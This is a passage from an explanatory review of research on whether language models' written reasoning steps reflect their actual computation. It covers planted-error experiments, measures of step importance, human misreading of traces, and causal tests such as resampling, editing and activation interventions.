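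Xin avoided these difficulties with a task in which every correct step is known. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D, and the model tracks them through up to 24 swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each one. Suppose the boxes hold B, A, C, D after the first swap. Xin replaces this with a wrong arrangement, such as C, A, B, D, and lets the model continue. If the next swap exchanges boxes 3 and 4, the true result is B, A, D, C, but a model that relies on the written step will give C, A, D, B.

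The largest models tested, two versions of Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, followed the edit in 97% and nearly 100% of cases. The smallest, two versions with 0.6 billion, followed it in 16% and 18%. Part of this gap exists because a model that can't track the boxes can't follow an edit either. On problems where the small models had made no mistake before the edited step, their rates were 39% and 44%, still far below the large models' rates. Without written steps, every capable model performed close to chance (one in 24) on problems with four or more swaps.

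On this task, a large model's text contains most of the intermediate results that matter. Two runs whose text contains the same arrangements almost certainly share a computation at the level of these results, and two with different arrangements usually reach different answers. However, the task has only one obvious procedure, so it doesn't test whether a model uses the strategy it writes down when several are available.

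Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar test on ordinary questions. They took correct solutions from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, put an error in one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue.

| Questions | Normally answered correctly | Planted errors that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
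| Academic multiple choice (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more often it passed on the error. The labels for this result are fairly reliable. Two blinded annotators read 500 continuations and agreed with each other on every one about whether the model had passed on the error. Their judgments matched the original labels on 96% of the continuations, but on only 76% when the labels also distinguished between openly correcting the error and just ignoring it.

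In a less favourable check, on one subset of the hard tasks, the annotators decided that the model had ignored 40% of the errors it had supposedly passed on. If that held for all the hard tasks, the 40.9% would fall to about 25%, which is close to the figure for multiple choice but still far above the figure for word problems.

Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the variation they could explain to task difficulty and under 1% to the kind of error. That seems to understate how much the kind of error matters, since an error can change the answer only if it is in something the method uses. On the multi-step arithmetic in the hard set, changed numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. Misleading remarks did so only 19% to 24% of the time on the three computational tasks in that set, which include this arithmetic.

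Difficulty also depends on the model. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 solved 98.5% of the four-digit multiplications with no written steps or filler, while GPT-5.2 solved 33.2%. GPT-5.2 could therefore need to write out steps that GPT-5.5 can usually do without. By Jia and Mu's measure, contest problems like the towers are easy for the models that Yang and colleagues tested, because those models solved nearly all of them. Verdicts on those traces may be weaker evidence about computation than verdicts on traces from problems that the models only sometimes solve.

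### Can readers find the steps that matter?

If only some of the written steps influence the answer, annotators would have to find those steps before they could compare computations. Du and colleagues tested whether the text makes this possible. They measured a step's importance by its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

advantage = chance of the original answer after the step − chance of the original answer before it.

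In one geometry solution, the model twice checked for an error, in two sentences that look equally important. The first check, of how it had set up the problem, had an advantage of zero. The second, of the coordinates of point A, exposed a wrong sign and raised the chance of a correct answer from about 52% to about 94%.

Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8% of the steps in one small model's solutions. Language models used as judges found them more often than chance, but far less accurately than measurement noise would have allowed. Du and colleagues also trained models for the task. Of the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in solutions with a wrong answer, but only 8% to 16% were in solutions with a correct one. The trained models therefore did worse on correct solutions, which are what most strategy studies compare.

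Human readers may do no better. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy et al., 2025) tested whether people could identify which step of a trace had influenced another, using correct answers established by experiment. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where many agreed, the majority was right only 42% of the time. So even high agreement between annotators is not evidence that they have found the steps that matter.

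Traces that are easier to understand may not solve the problem. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared several kinds of trace as training material. DeepSeek-R1's traces improved accuracy the most, but people rated them the hardest to understand and predict.

Advantage measures how much a step changes the model's chances of success, not the step's role in the argument. If a model solves the towers problem correctly on every attempt, the step that calculates 560 has an advantage of zero, although the written total depends on it. Du and colleagues acknowledge this difference. A reader could therefore correctly identify the decisive move of a solution, in Yang and colleagues' sense, without knowing which step most changed the model's chances.

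### Tests that connect the text to the computation

Several kinds of experiment could provide evidence that a human verdict lacks. The least intrusive is to resample from a step, as Du and colleagues did, because it leaves the text as the model wrote it. For a matching trace, a researcher would restart the model many times just before it puts the unused cube on top and just after. If the chance of reaching 1,260 rose from 60% to 95%, the idea mattered to that run. If it was 97% both times, the model would probably have reached that answer anyway. The test would show whether the difference the annotators noticed affected the outcome, but not whether the later steps used the idea.

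Editing a step tests that more directly. If changing 560 to 570 in a casework trace changes the total to 1,270, the answer depends on that number. A "same" verdict on two casework traces would be stronger evidence of similar internal reasoning if both totals changed this way. If the answer stays at 1,260, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have switched to another internal way of computing it. Barez and colleagues also warn that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write. The unusual text, rather than the edited number, could then have caused a change in the answer.

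A planted error can distinguish two strategies if only one of them would carry the error forward. For the towers, a researcher could let the model state its method in each trace, insert one of two false statements, and have the model finish the trace.

| False statement | If the answer rests on casework | If it rests on the matching | If the model remembers the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8! / (2! 3! 3!) = 570 | 1,270 | 1,260 | 1,260 |
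| 9! = 362,592 | 1,260 | 1,259 | 1,260 |

A trace that reads like the matching but ends in 1,270 after the first statement would suggest that the model was using the casework. For a pair judged "different", the test could show whether the two answers come from different calculations. Only the wrong answers are informative, because a result of 1,260 after both statements could mean that the model remembered the answer, used inclusion-exclusion or noticed the error. Jia and Mu's results for word problems suggest that this result would be common.

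Another limit is that the test identifies which numbers the answer depends on, and two solutions can share those numbers but differ in their main idea. The hybrid solution adds 280, 420 and 560, so it would respond to the planted errors like the casework, although the rubric for the towers groups it with the matching. Changing the problem to towers seven cubes high would separate the hybrid from the casework, because the hybrid's main idea would fail and the casework would still work.

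A researcher can also change the model instead of the text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes tests that make a model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and then check whether its answer changes. Applied to a pair of traces, such a test could show whether both answers depend on the same knowledge, such as the formula for arranging identical cubes. The thesis reports that the results of these tests are related to those of tests that edit the text, but that the two kinds of test aren't interchangeable.

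Comparing activations would show whether two runs with the same written strategy are also similar inside the model, but differences in length seriously complicate the comparison. Gjølbye and colleagues treated the model's successive internal states as points on a path and divided the straight-line distance from start to finish by the length of the path. After they corrected for trace length, harder problems had more direct paths. Before the correction, harder problems appeared to have less direct paths, because they also produced longer traces and this ratio tends to fall as a trace gets longer. Without such a correction, a short casework run and a long one could look like different computations.

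Similar activations are still only a correlation, so to show that an internal state affects the answer, researchers have to change the state and see whether the answer changes. When Anthropic's team replaced the concept of Texas with California while Claude was working out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. It is harder to change a whole way of reasoning like this. Jia and Mu could predict from the internal states whether a model would pass on a planted error, but pushing the states in one direction did not change the model's behavior. Pushing in eight directions at once changed the outcome for only about a quarter of the runs that had passed on the error.

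The planted-error test is probably the most practical of these for pairs that annotators have already judged, because it needs no access to the model's internal states. A researcher could take 20 pairs judged "same" and 20 judged "different", plant suitable errors in all 80 traces, and count the pairs in which both answers change as expected if the two traces used the same strategy. If this happened in most of the "same" pairs and few of the "different" ones, the verdicts would be reasonable evidence about that model's computation on those problems. With 20 pairs of each kind, the study could detect only a large difference between the two groups.
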